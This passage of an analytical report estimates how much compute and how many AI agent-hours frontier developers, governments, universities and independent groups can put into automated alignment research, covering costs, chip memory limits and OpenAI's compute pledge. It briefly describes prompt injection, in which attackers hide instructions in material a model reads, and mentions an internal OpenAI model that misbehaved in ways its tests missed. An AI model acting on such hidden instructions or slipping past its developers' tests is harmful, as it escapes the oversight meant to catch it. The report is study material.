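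Two larger runs used far more compute. Twelve agents worked for seven days on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve did the same on one with 72 billion. Each agent had eight H100s for its experiments, and the target models had to improve on ten kinds of behaviour at once.

Anthropic also gave Claude Sonnet 5 a more capable model to align, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8 closes 72%. This is better evidence that agents can help align production models than the April trial provided, but it covers only the ten failures, as rated by Petri. Anthropic has not tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

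### What an agent-hour costs

Chen and colleagues put the cost of one agent at roughly $4 an hour in API inference, the price a customer would pay to use the model. They paid their human researchers $150 an hour. April's $22 figure also covers model training, so the $4 figure is not an update of it.

Adding chips for experiments makes the studies easier to compare. At November's price of $2.95 per H100-hour, and treating an H200 as costing the same, an agent with one chip costs about $7 an hour. An agent with eight H100s, as in the larger August runs, costs:

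**$4 + 8 × $2.95 = $27.60 an hour**

Experiments make up 86% of that. Even this figure excludes the chips used to score the results, which involved running each trained model through 548 test conversations.

| Cost per hour | What it covers | Hours for $1 million | Equivalent for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Agent's inference only | 250,000 | 29 agents |
| about $7 | Inference and one H200 | 144,000 | 16 agents |
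| $22 | Inference and training, April study | 45,000 | 5 agents |
| about $28 | Inference and eight H100s | 36,000 | 4 agents |
| $150 | Researcher's pay, without compute | 6,700 | 3 full-time researchers |

Using the $4 price for research that needs eight chips per agent would overestimate the hours sevenfold. The easiest way to catch this mistake is to multiply the number of agents by the chips each one needs. In the top row, 29 agents with eight chips each would need 232 H100s, which would cost $6 million a year to rent.

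The $4 and $150 figures both exclude the cost of experiments, but they cover different kinds of work. A person spent eight hours producing one untested idea, while an agent spends part of each hour waiting for training to finish. The ten August runs used at most 2,400 agent-hours and produced 1,601 methods, so each agent started a half-hour training run about every hour and a half on average. An agent that worked on theory without waiting for experiments could use more tokens per hour and cost more than $4.

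### From hardware to digital workers

Another approach starts with a company's chips instead of its prices. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run with its GPT-5 model:

1. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e, of which 44%, or 480,000, ran models for users.
2. Allowing for the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve during inference, these could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day.
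3. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token (a word or part of a word), which implies tens of trillions of tokens a day.
4. As a check, ChatGPT's estimated 4 billion daily messages, at 4,000 tokens each plus a quarter more for other customers, came to 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.
5. Dividing this by the tokens needed for one person's working day gave the number of workers.

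The last step, converting tokens into workers, is the least certain. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which implies 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person one hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined median estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

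Dividing OpenAI's compute by an estimate of the human brain's compute gives only about 100,000 workers. That is about one-seventieth of the median estimate, although Epoch AI's article describes it as 500 times lower.

The digital-worker estimate measures how much human work the chips could replace on tasks that AI can do, while an agent-hour measures how long an agent runs. Seven million digital workers doing eight hours each would supply 56 million hours of human-equivalent work a day. The 480,000 H100e run for 11.5 million H100e-hours a day, so each H100e-hour supplies about 4.9 human-equivalent hours. Across Epoch AI's interval, the figure ranges from 0.3 to about 200.

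The figure also includes only the compute for inference, not for experiments. Giving each of the seven million researchers one H100e for experiments would take more than six times OpenAI's whole fleet at the time. The 56% of the fleet not used for inference, about 616,000 H100e, could support at most 616,000 researchers at one H100e each, or 77,000 at eight each.

The choice of model also makes a large difference. A newer Epoch AI report, summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist worldwide if they run on cheap models. This number is a poor measure of research capacity, because a cheap model may be good enough to sort search results but not to design a safety experiment.

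### Why H100e is a poor measure of agent capacity

The H100e rating measures arithmetic speed, but an agent's speed often depends on memory. To produce each token, the chips must read the model's weights and the agent's stored context, which is the record of everything it has read and written so far. Agents accumulate a lot of context. In the coding sessions SemiAnalysis uses to test hardware (*AgentX v1.0 methodology*), the median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. SemiAnalysis calls this a "systems problem", in which memory and the links between chips matter as much as the chips themselves.

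Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives enough detail about one open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, to work out what this means. Its weights take up about 500 gigabytes (GB), and each token of context takes about 35 kilobytes. An agent with 142,000 tokens of context therefore needs about 5 GB. The weights have to be stored only once for each group of connected chips, and the memory left over limits the number of agents:

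| Hardware | Total memory | Room for agents | Agents per chip | H100e per chip | Agents per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 A100s (40 GB each) | 320 GB | none | 0 | 0.315 | 0 |
| Server with 8 H100s | 640 GB | 140 GB | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Server with 8 H200s | 1,128 GB | 628 GB | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Rack with 72 GB200s | 13,400 GB | 12,900 GB | 36 | 2.53 | 14 |
| Rack with 72 GB300s | 20,700 GB | 20,200 GB | 56 | 2.53 | 22 |

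An H200 has the same H100e rating as an H100 because its arithmetic is no faster, but its memory has room for more than four times as many agents. A single server of the older A100s can't hold the model, although several could split it over a network and run it more slowly. These agent counts are upper limits, since real systems also need memory for other purposes and have to respond quickly enough.

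Prices suggest that an agent uses more hardware than this. At $2.95 per H100-hour, the $4 of inference would rent 1.4 H100s for an hour, while the table implies about 0.3. The price of inference has to cover the developer's profit and other costs, and Opus 4.8 may need more memory than Kimi K2.6. An outside group that buys inference should use the price, but the hardware estimate is a better starting point for a developer's own fleet.

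The number of agents a chip can run also depends on the length of the context. Epoch AI estimates that all 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000. At 35 tokens a second for each agent, each chip could run 168 agents with the shorter input but only four with the longer one. Four is probably too low for research agents, because the estimate includes reprocessing the whole input for every request. In an example session from SemiAnalysis, 93% of the input was already in memory from earlier requests.

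### Measured agents on old and new chips

Direct measurements show an even larger gap between chip generations. For *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), Artificial Analysis replayed recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns on several systems, adding simultaneous agents until their speed fell below a target of 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second. According to gentic.news, the GB300 rack ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as a server of H200s on the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

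Artificial Analysis counted only the power used by the GPUs. Nvidia rates the GB300 at about 1,400 watts and the H200 at 700, so 20 times as many agents per megawatt means roughly 40 times as many per chip:

**20 × (1,400 ÷ 700) ÷ 2.53 ≈ 16 times as many agents per H100e**

An H100e of GB300s could therefore support up to 16 times as many agents as an H100e of H200s. These chips differ only 1.4-fold in the memory table. Faster links among the 72 chips and support for 4-bit arithmetic probably explain some of the remaining gap.

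The ratio of 16 is best treated as an upper limit. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 system and warns that that setup may have more room for improvement. Forkast reports that Artificial Analysis developed the test with Nvidia. The gap might be smaller at the slowest speed target, which would be fast enough for many research agents. Nvidia expects software improvements to raise performance further, so the ratio will change.

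*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales to estimate that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

These growth rates also suggest how much better the new chips are. If both describe the total stock, compute measured in H100e grew from 1 to 2.6 over the year, an addition of 1.6, while agent capacity grew from 1 to 4.6, an addition of 3.6. The added chips could therefore run 3.6 ÷ 1.6, or 2.25, times as many agents per H100e as the older stock. This ratio is far below 16, partly because the older stock already included many Blackwell chips. It is a better guide to the average chip, while 16 is how far apart the extremes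 might be.

### What this does to a sector with older chips

Take a sector that has 1% of the world's H100e, all of it in H100s, while everyone else has GB300s. From the memory table, an agent's inference takes 0.29 H100e on the H100s and 0.045 on the GB300s. The sector's share of the world's agents depends on how many chips each one needs for experiments:

| Experiments per agent | H100e per agent, older chips | H100e per agent, newer chips | Sector's share of agents |
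|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.045 | 0.16% |
| 1 H100e | 1.29 | 1.045 | 0.81% |
| 8 H100e | 8.29 | 8.045 | 0.97% |

If the gap were 16-fold, as in the benchmark, the first two shares would fall to about 0.06% and 0.6%, while the share with eight chips per agent would still be above 0.9%. H100e is therefore a reasonable measure for research that is mostly model training, but it greatly overstates what older chips can do for agents that mostly read, reason and write.

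Governments and universities own many older chips, which puts them at a disadvantage. They can avoid much of it by paying a developer to run the agents and using their own chips for the experiments. But at $4 an hour each, 100 agents running all year would cost $3.5 million, more than renting an H100 for each agent.

### Why an agent-hour is not a unit of progress

In the larger August runs, progress per agent-hour varied widely. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the agents' best score reached 11.2 in the first two hours, or 24 agent-hours. The remaining 2,000 or so agent-hours added only 10.4 points. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the best score rose from 4.2 after two hours to 38.7 on the third day. It did not improve in the last 80 hours, which used 960 agent-hours, or about $26,000 at $27.60 per agent-hour.

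Higher scores didn't always mean safer behaviour either. When Chen and colleagues tested a range of the prompt-injection methods with Petri, the middling method produced an improvement of 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the best. On deception, the best method did no better than a middling one. With only four methods tested on each failure, they could not tell whether progress had stopped or just slowed.

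Some hours of research produced no general improvement. One team optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2% on one related benchmark, and it widened the gap by 12% on another.

Doubling the number of agents may largely duplicate the same work, because more agents don't necessarily produce more ideas. In April, agents without assigned starting points soon settled on similar methods and made much less progress than those given different directions. In August, five agents that began with five different human ideas returned to similar methods after about 20 attempts and scored no higher in the end than agents without this guidance. Of the methods proposed for sycophancy, 98% used the same basic technique.

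An hour of work by Claude Opus 4.6 is not equivalent to an hour by a later model, and neither is equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time on every task. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

Both Anthropic studies used problems that a computer could score. If a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, the agents have no score to optimise, and people have to judge the results. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, so each attempt would need far more compute than half an hour on one chip. The same number of H100e would then support many fewer agent-hours, and the agents would test fewer ideas per hour.

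## Estimating each sector's share, and how uncertain it is

A sector's share of automated alignment research depends on how much compute it has (*C*), what fraction of that compute goes to alignment (*f*), and how many agent-hours each H100e supplies (*a*). Multiply the three for one sector, then divide by the total for all sectors:

**share = (C × f × a) ÷ (sum of C × f × a over all sectors)**

Chip counts give a fair estimate of *C*, and published experiments give a rough estimate of *a*. If every sector gets the same number of agent-hours from an H100e, *a* cancels out of the formula. The result depends most on *f*, but almost nothing about *f* is public.

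### The most each sector could supply

Setting *f* to 100% gives the maximum a sector could supply. For the five frontier developers, it makes sense to count only R&D compute, about half of their 6.13 million H100e, because the rest serves paying customers.

| Sector | H100e it could switch to alignment | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Five frontier developers, R&D only | 3,070,000 | 94% |
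| Governments, named machines | 173,000 | 5% |
| Universities, central estimate | 33,000 | 1% |
| Independent organisations, central estimate | 1,300 | 0.04% |

The developers' figure dates from December 2025 and the others from October 2026, so the developers' current lead is larger than this.

A developer can move R&D compute quickly. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows that the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% in the following week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI could presumably switch as much compute to alignment in a week. Governments and universities would need longer, because they have promised much of their machine time to chemists, climate scientists and others.

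No sector is likely to come near its maximum. Epoch AI argued in October 2026 that the chips now being installed could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, but the organisations that control the chips decide how many of those agents work on alignment.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known figure for *f* comes from a promise OpenAI made in July 2023. It announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

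Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the Superalignment team who said it never received anything close to 20%. The team got its compute through the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs between budgets. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. The six spoke anonymously, but one of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

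OpenAI later told US senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, and that it was still keeping the pledge. The original announcement did say that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it has used for this work, so outsiders can't check whether it is keeping the pledge. The four years run until July 2027.

The pledge was also much smaller than "20% of OpenAI's compute" suggests, because it applied only to what the company had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of that year, and 20% of that is 20,600. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to spread the 20% over the four years. The table compares three readings that the source mentioned with the roughly 900,000 H100e that OpenAI used for R&D at the end of 2025:

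| Reading of the pledge | H100e for alignment in 2025 | Share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | 20,600 | 2.3% |
| 5% in each of the four years | 5,150 | 0.6% |
| 1% a year at first, most of it in the last year | 1,030 | 0.1% |

If "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, every row would be higher. Even so, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while spending only 1% or 2% of its 2025 R&D compute on alignment. A value of 20% for *f* today would probably be about ten times too high.

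### What developers have disclosed since

The five developers, and the governments and universities that own large machines, do not appear to have published the share of their compute that goes to alignment. OpenAI's September report comes closest, but it sorts the output of researchers' coding agents by phase of research, such as design, building and analysis, and doesn't separate alignment from other work.

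Two other figures from OpenAI are easy to mistake for *f*. During the restrictions of summer 2026, most of the GPUs assigned to Astra-class reinforcement-learning experiments went to runs for testing safety and security improvements. This figure covers one class of experiment over two and a half unusual weeks, and much of the testing concerned security. The other figure, reported in the newsletter The Rundown AI, is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Monitoring is a safety measure, but most of it is routine checking rather than research.

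Including monitoring could nearly triple the estimate of safety compute. Suppose OpenAI monitored a tenth of the 840,000 H100e it used for inference at the end of 2025, and monitoring took 20% as much compute as the inference it covered. The monitoring would then take about 17,000 H100e. If alignment research took 1% of R&D compute, or 9,000 H100e, adding the monitoring would bring the total to about 26,000 H100e. A developer that announces a figure for "safety compute" should therefore say what it includes.

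Published experiments give only a very low minimum for the compute used on alignment. Anthropic's two largest published runs of alignment agents, in August 2026, used 24 agents with eight H100s each for a week. That is 32,256 chip-hours, equivalent to fewer than four H100s running for a year. If Anthropic devoted 1% of its R&D compute to alignment, that would be about 7,200 H100e, roughly 2,000 times as much. Either most of Anthropic's alignment compute goes to other work, some of it unpublished, or the true fraction is well below 1%.

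Counting safety papers doesn't help much either. A theoretical argument and a month of training runs each count as one paper.

### OpenAI's spending on coding agents

More is public about how much OpenAI's researchers spend on AI agents, though not about what the agents work on. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher used over $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

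Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimates the growth rate by fitting trend lines that can change slope partway through. Two simpler calculations give slightly slower growth:

- Willison (2026) reads the median off OpenAI's chart as about $50 a day in April and $600 in late August. That is a 12-fold rise in nearly five months, or a doubling every 1.3 months.
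- OpenAI reports that the median number of tokens its research staff generated rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, which is a doubling every 1.2 months.

The median stayed near $160 through early July and then almost quadrupled in a few weeks. Willison's best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the monthly doubling was a single jump that won't recur until the next big model.

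Monthly doubling can't last long in any case. If half of the researchers spend at least $600 a day and a tenth spend at least $7,000, the average is at least 0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000, or $940. For a research staff of 2,000, which is a guess, that comes to nearly $700 million a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If spending started at $700 million a year and doubled every month, it would pass $50 billion a year in a little over six months.

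The same average suggests these agents are expensive to run. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, or about 25 agent-hours per researcher per day. Dividing $940 by 25 gives at least $38 per agent-hour, compared with $4 for inference in Anthropic's August study. The two OpenAI figures may not cover exactly the same people and days, but an estimate based on $4 could greatly overstate how many agent-hours a developer gets from its research inference.

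None of this gives a value for *f*, and spending per person varies too much to estimate one from the number of alignment researchers. Fifty researchers would use $11 million of inference a year at the median rate and $128 million at the 90th percentile. The first figure is a third of the $34 million estimated for the compute of all independent safety researchers, and the second is almost four times that estimate.

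### A base case

With no published fraction, the calculation has to start from an assumption. If 1% of the developers' R&D compute goes to alignment, the amount is:

**6.13 million × 50% × 1% ≈ 31,000 H100e**

One percent falls between the first two readings of OpenAI's pledge. If each agent needs 1.2 H100e, including one for experiments, 31,000 H100e could run about 26,000 agents at once. If each needs eight H100e for experiments instead of one, the same compute could run about 3,800. Both figures are for agents using all of the alignment compute, but human researchers also need some for their own experiments.

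To match the developers, universities would have to devote about 31,000 H100e to alignment. That is 93% of the central estimate of their compute, 33,000 H100e, so they would have to cancel nearly all other work on their machines. At the low estimate of 10,000, they couldn't match the developers even if they used all their compute. Even with 100,000 H100e, which is more than the high estimate, they would have to devote 31% of it to alignment.

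The next table adds the other sectors and gives a range for each, in H100e devoted to alignment:

| Sector | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five frontier developers | 7,800 | 31,000 | 188,000 |
| Governments | 280 | 840 | 4,700 |
| Universities | 30 | 330 | 4,500 |
| Independent organisations | 230 | 1,300 | 4,200 |
| **All except the developers** | **540** | **2,470** | **13,400** |

The three columns assume that alignment gets 0.3%, 1% and 5% of the relevant compute, and they apply the same fractions to developers, governments and universities. These fractions are guesses. For developers, the relevant compute is the half used for R&D, out of a total of 5.2 to 7.5 million H100e. For governments, it is the 41,000 H100e probably used for AI work, or 70,000 in the high case, and the table adds what the UK AI Security Institute rents. For universities, it is everything they own, which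 is generous because much of it is used for other sciences. The independent organisations' compute is already limited to alignment work, so no fraction is applied.

In the middle column, the developers supply 93% of the total, independent organisations 4%, governments 2.5% and universities 1%. Independent organisations rank second, even though they have less than 1% as much compute as governments, because they use all of it for alignment.

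Combining the columns in different ways shows how far the developers' share could move:

| Case | Developers (H100e) | Everyone else (H100e) | Developers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers low, others high | 7,800 | 13,400 | 37% |
| Developers low, others middle | 7,800 | 2,470 | 76% |
| All middle | 31,000 | 2,470 | 93% |
| Developers high, others low | 188,000 | 540 | 99.7% |

The 37% case is possible but unlikely. Governments and universities would have to devote nearly 17 times as large a fraction of their compute to alignment as the developers do, and the high estimates of their hardware would also have to be right.

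The developers' share has probably risen since December 2025. If the five still had 38% of the 33 million H100e running in October 2026, they had 12.5 million. One percent of half of that is 63,000 H100e, which would raise their share to 96%. To match that, universities would need almost twice as much compute as they own.

Differences in *a* would widen the gap a little. For agents that only read, reason and write, an H100e of older chips can support about a sixth as many agents as an H100e of the newest chips. Applying this ratio to government and campus machines would reduce the others' share in the middle case from 7% to under 6%. The effect is small because more than half of the others' alignment compute is rented, and most of the developers' chips in 2025 were not the newest either.

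### Which input matters most

Many of the inputs could be wrong by some factor, such as two, in either direction. Estimators usually give such inputs a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Epoch AI does this for most of the uncertain inputs in its estimates of developers' compute. The middle 90% of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the spread of an input follows from the two ends of its 90% interval:

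**spread = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29**

For OpenAI's compute, this is ln(2.19 ÷ 1.25) ÷ 3.29, or 0.17. The other inputs compare as follows:

| Input | 90% interval | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI's compute (later model run) | 0.59–0.79 million | 0.09 |
| Five developers' total compute | 5.2–7.5 million | 0.11 |
| Share used for R&D (guess) | 40–65% | 0.15 |
| OpenAI's compute | 1.25–2.19 million | 0.17 |
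| Anthropic's compute | 0.84–1.72 million | 0.22 |
| Google DeepMind's compute | 1.01–2.55 million | 0.28 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs' compute | 0.61–1.64 million | 0.30 |
| Fraction of R&D spent on alignment (guess) | 0.3–5% | 0.86 |

When independent inputs multiply, the squares of their spreads add up. The developers' alignment compute therefore has a spread of √(0.11² + 0.15² + 0.86²), or 0.88. The alignment fraction accounts for about 95% of the sum under the root.

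A spread of 0.88 means that the true value could be about four times higher or lower than the median. Even if Epoch AI learned from further work on chip sales exactly how many chips the five developers had, the spread would fall only to 0.87. But if the developers disclosed their alignment fraction precisely enough to narrow it to 0.8–1.2%, the spread would fall to 0.22, and the estimate would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.4. Each developer could disclose this in one sentence of its annual safety report.

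The result is not very sensitive to the width of the guessed range. Even if the true fraction were almost certainly between 0.5% and 2%, its spread would be 0.42, almost four times that of the developers' total compute.

### Errors that inputs share

The formula for combining spreads assumes that the errors are independent, but some are not. Epoch AI applies the same deployment lag, half a quarter to two quarters, to Google and Meta. If installation took longer than Epoch AI's median assumption, both companies would have fewer working chips. If both operating shares were at the low end of their intervals, the five developers' total would drop by about 470,000 H100e, or 8%. A longer lag would also lower OpenAI's estimate, because its new capacity in 2025 would have included fewer of the faster Blackwell chips.

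Errors can also be linked within a single estimate. In Epoch AI's simulation, the guesses for DeepMind's share of Google's cloud compute and its share of Google's internal compute have a correlation of 50%, so when one is high, the other tends to be high too. Treating them as independent would make DeepMind's interval too narrow.

Shared error matters far more for the alignment fraction. If the five developers' fractions varied independently, high ones would partly offset low ones, and the total would be uncertain by a factor of only about two. But the same commercial pressure could keep all five low, or the same broad definition of alignment could make them all look high. If the fractions moved together completely, the factor would be about four. The true factor is probably between two and four.

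An error common to several estimates sometimes cancels out of the shares calculated from them. For example, an error in Nvidia's total sales barely affects how Google compares with Meta, but it does affect the comparison between sectors, because the government and university totals come from lists of named machines rather than from sales.

### What no interval covers

An interval describes the uncertainty in what the model includes. It can't allow for organisations the model leaves out, and some of those are large compared with the public and independent sectors:

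- Chinese companies owned about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. If they used half for R&D and 1% of that for alignment, they would add 6,000 H100e, more than twice the middle estimate for governments, universities and independent organisations together.
- Secret government machines could be hidden among the chips that the ownership data leave unassigned. If they came to 600,000 H100e and 1% went to alignment, they would also add 6,000, and the five developers' share would fall from 93% to 79%. There is no evidence that such machines exist on this scale.
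- The model-building teams at Microsoft and Amazon are missing from the developers' total, as are smaller AI companies.
- Nobody has counted the chips at Chinese universities.

Idle chips are another gap. The estimates include them, so the developers' working compute is lower by an unknown amount.

A figure published without an interval may be the least certain. Epoch AI says it has no probabilistic model for the ownership figures it publishes without intervals. The low and high columns for governments, universities and independent organisations also have no probabilistic model behind them.

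### Does more compute mean more influence?

A developer that supplies 93% of the agent-hours won't necessarily produce 93% of the useful results. Several factors could make its share higher or lower, some favouring outsiders and others the developers.

Outsiders don't need to own chips, since they can pay a developer to run its models. The scenarios already account for this because they estimate independent organisations' compute from their budgets. To match the developers' 31,000 H100e, outsiders would have to spend about $800 million a year at the November rental price, compared with an estimated $34 million now. Money alone might not be enough. The Rundown AI points out that smaller research organisations also need effective ways of working with agents, funding for repeated runs, and enough people to oversee them.

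Developers also have stronger models than the ones they sell. OpenAI used a general-purpose model internally that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During that limited use, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had missed, so OpenAI's staff could study the failures before outsiders could. The insiders' advantage varies by company. *My picture of the present in AI* argues that AI speeds up Anthropic's engineers more than OpenAI's, and OpenAI's substantially more than Google DeepMind's.

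This advantage is partly temporary. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber capabilities, and the lag in research ability may be similar. Security rules can also keep insiders from using their best model freely, as the restrictions on Astra did. A weaker model can still do useful alignment work, as Claude Sonnet 5 did on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8.

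Extra agents may bring diminishing returns. Stewart summarises a report by Epoch AI's head of economics, Philip Trammell, who argues that standard models of technological growth wrongly assume research can run in parallel without limit. In practice, someone has to divide the work, coordinate it and put the results together. If, for illustration, results grew with the square root of agent-hours, the developers' 12-fold lead in compute would become a 3.5-fold lead in results, and their share would fall from 93% to 78%.

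But a developer with spare compute can give each agent a larger experiment instead of adding agents. An agent could, for example, retrain a model close to the size of the developer's best one, which few outsiders have the compute to do. Outsiders may also face diminishing returns, especially if many small groups unknowingly try the same ideas. The square-root calculation treats them as one well-coordinated team, so it probably overestimates what they would achieve.

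Human attention limits both sides. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference systems. OpenAI also reports that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. If supervision is the main constraint, the number of experienced researchers may matter more than the number of chips. That could help universities, which have many researchers and little compute, though few of those researchers work on alignment.

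Finally, developers may not publish what they find, so agent-hours may overstate their influence on what other researchers know. In the middle case, if the developers published only 8% of their alignment work, other researchers would learn about as much from outsiders as from the developers. Agent-hours may also understate the developers' influence on the safety of their own models, because a developer can apply an unpublished method directly, while an outsider's method protects those models only if a developer reads about it, believes it and uses it.
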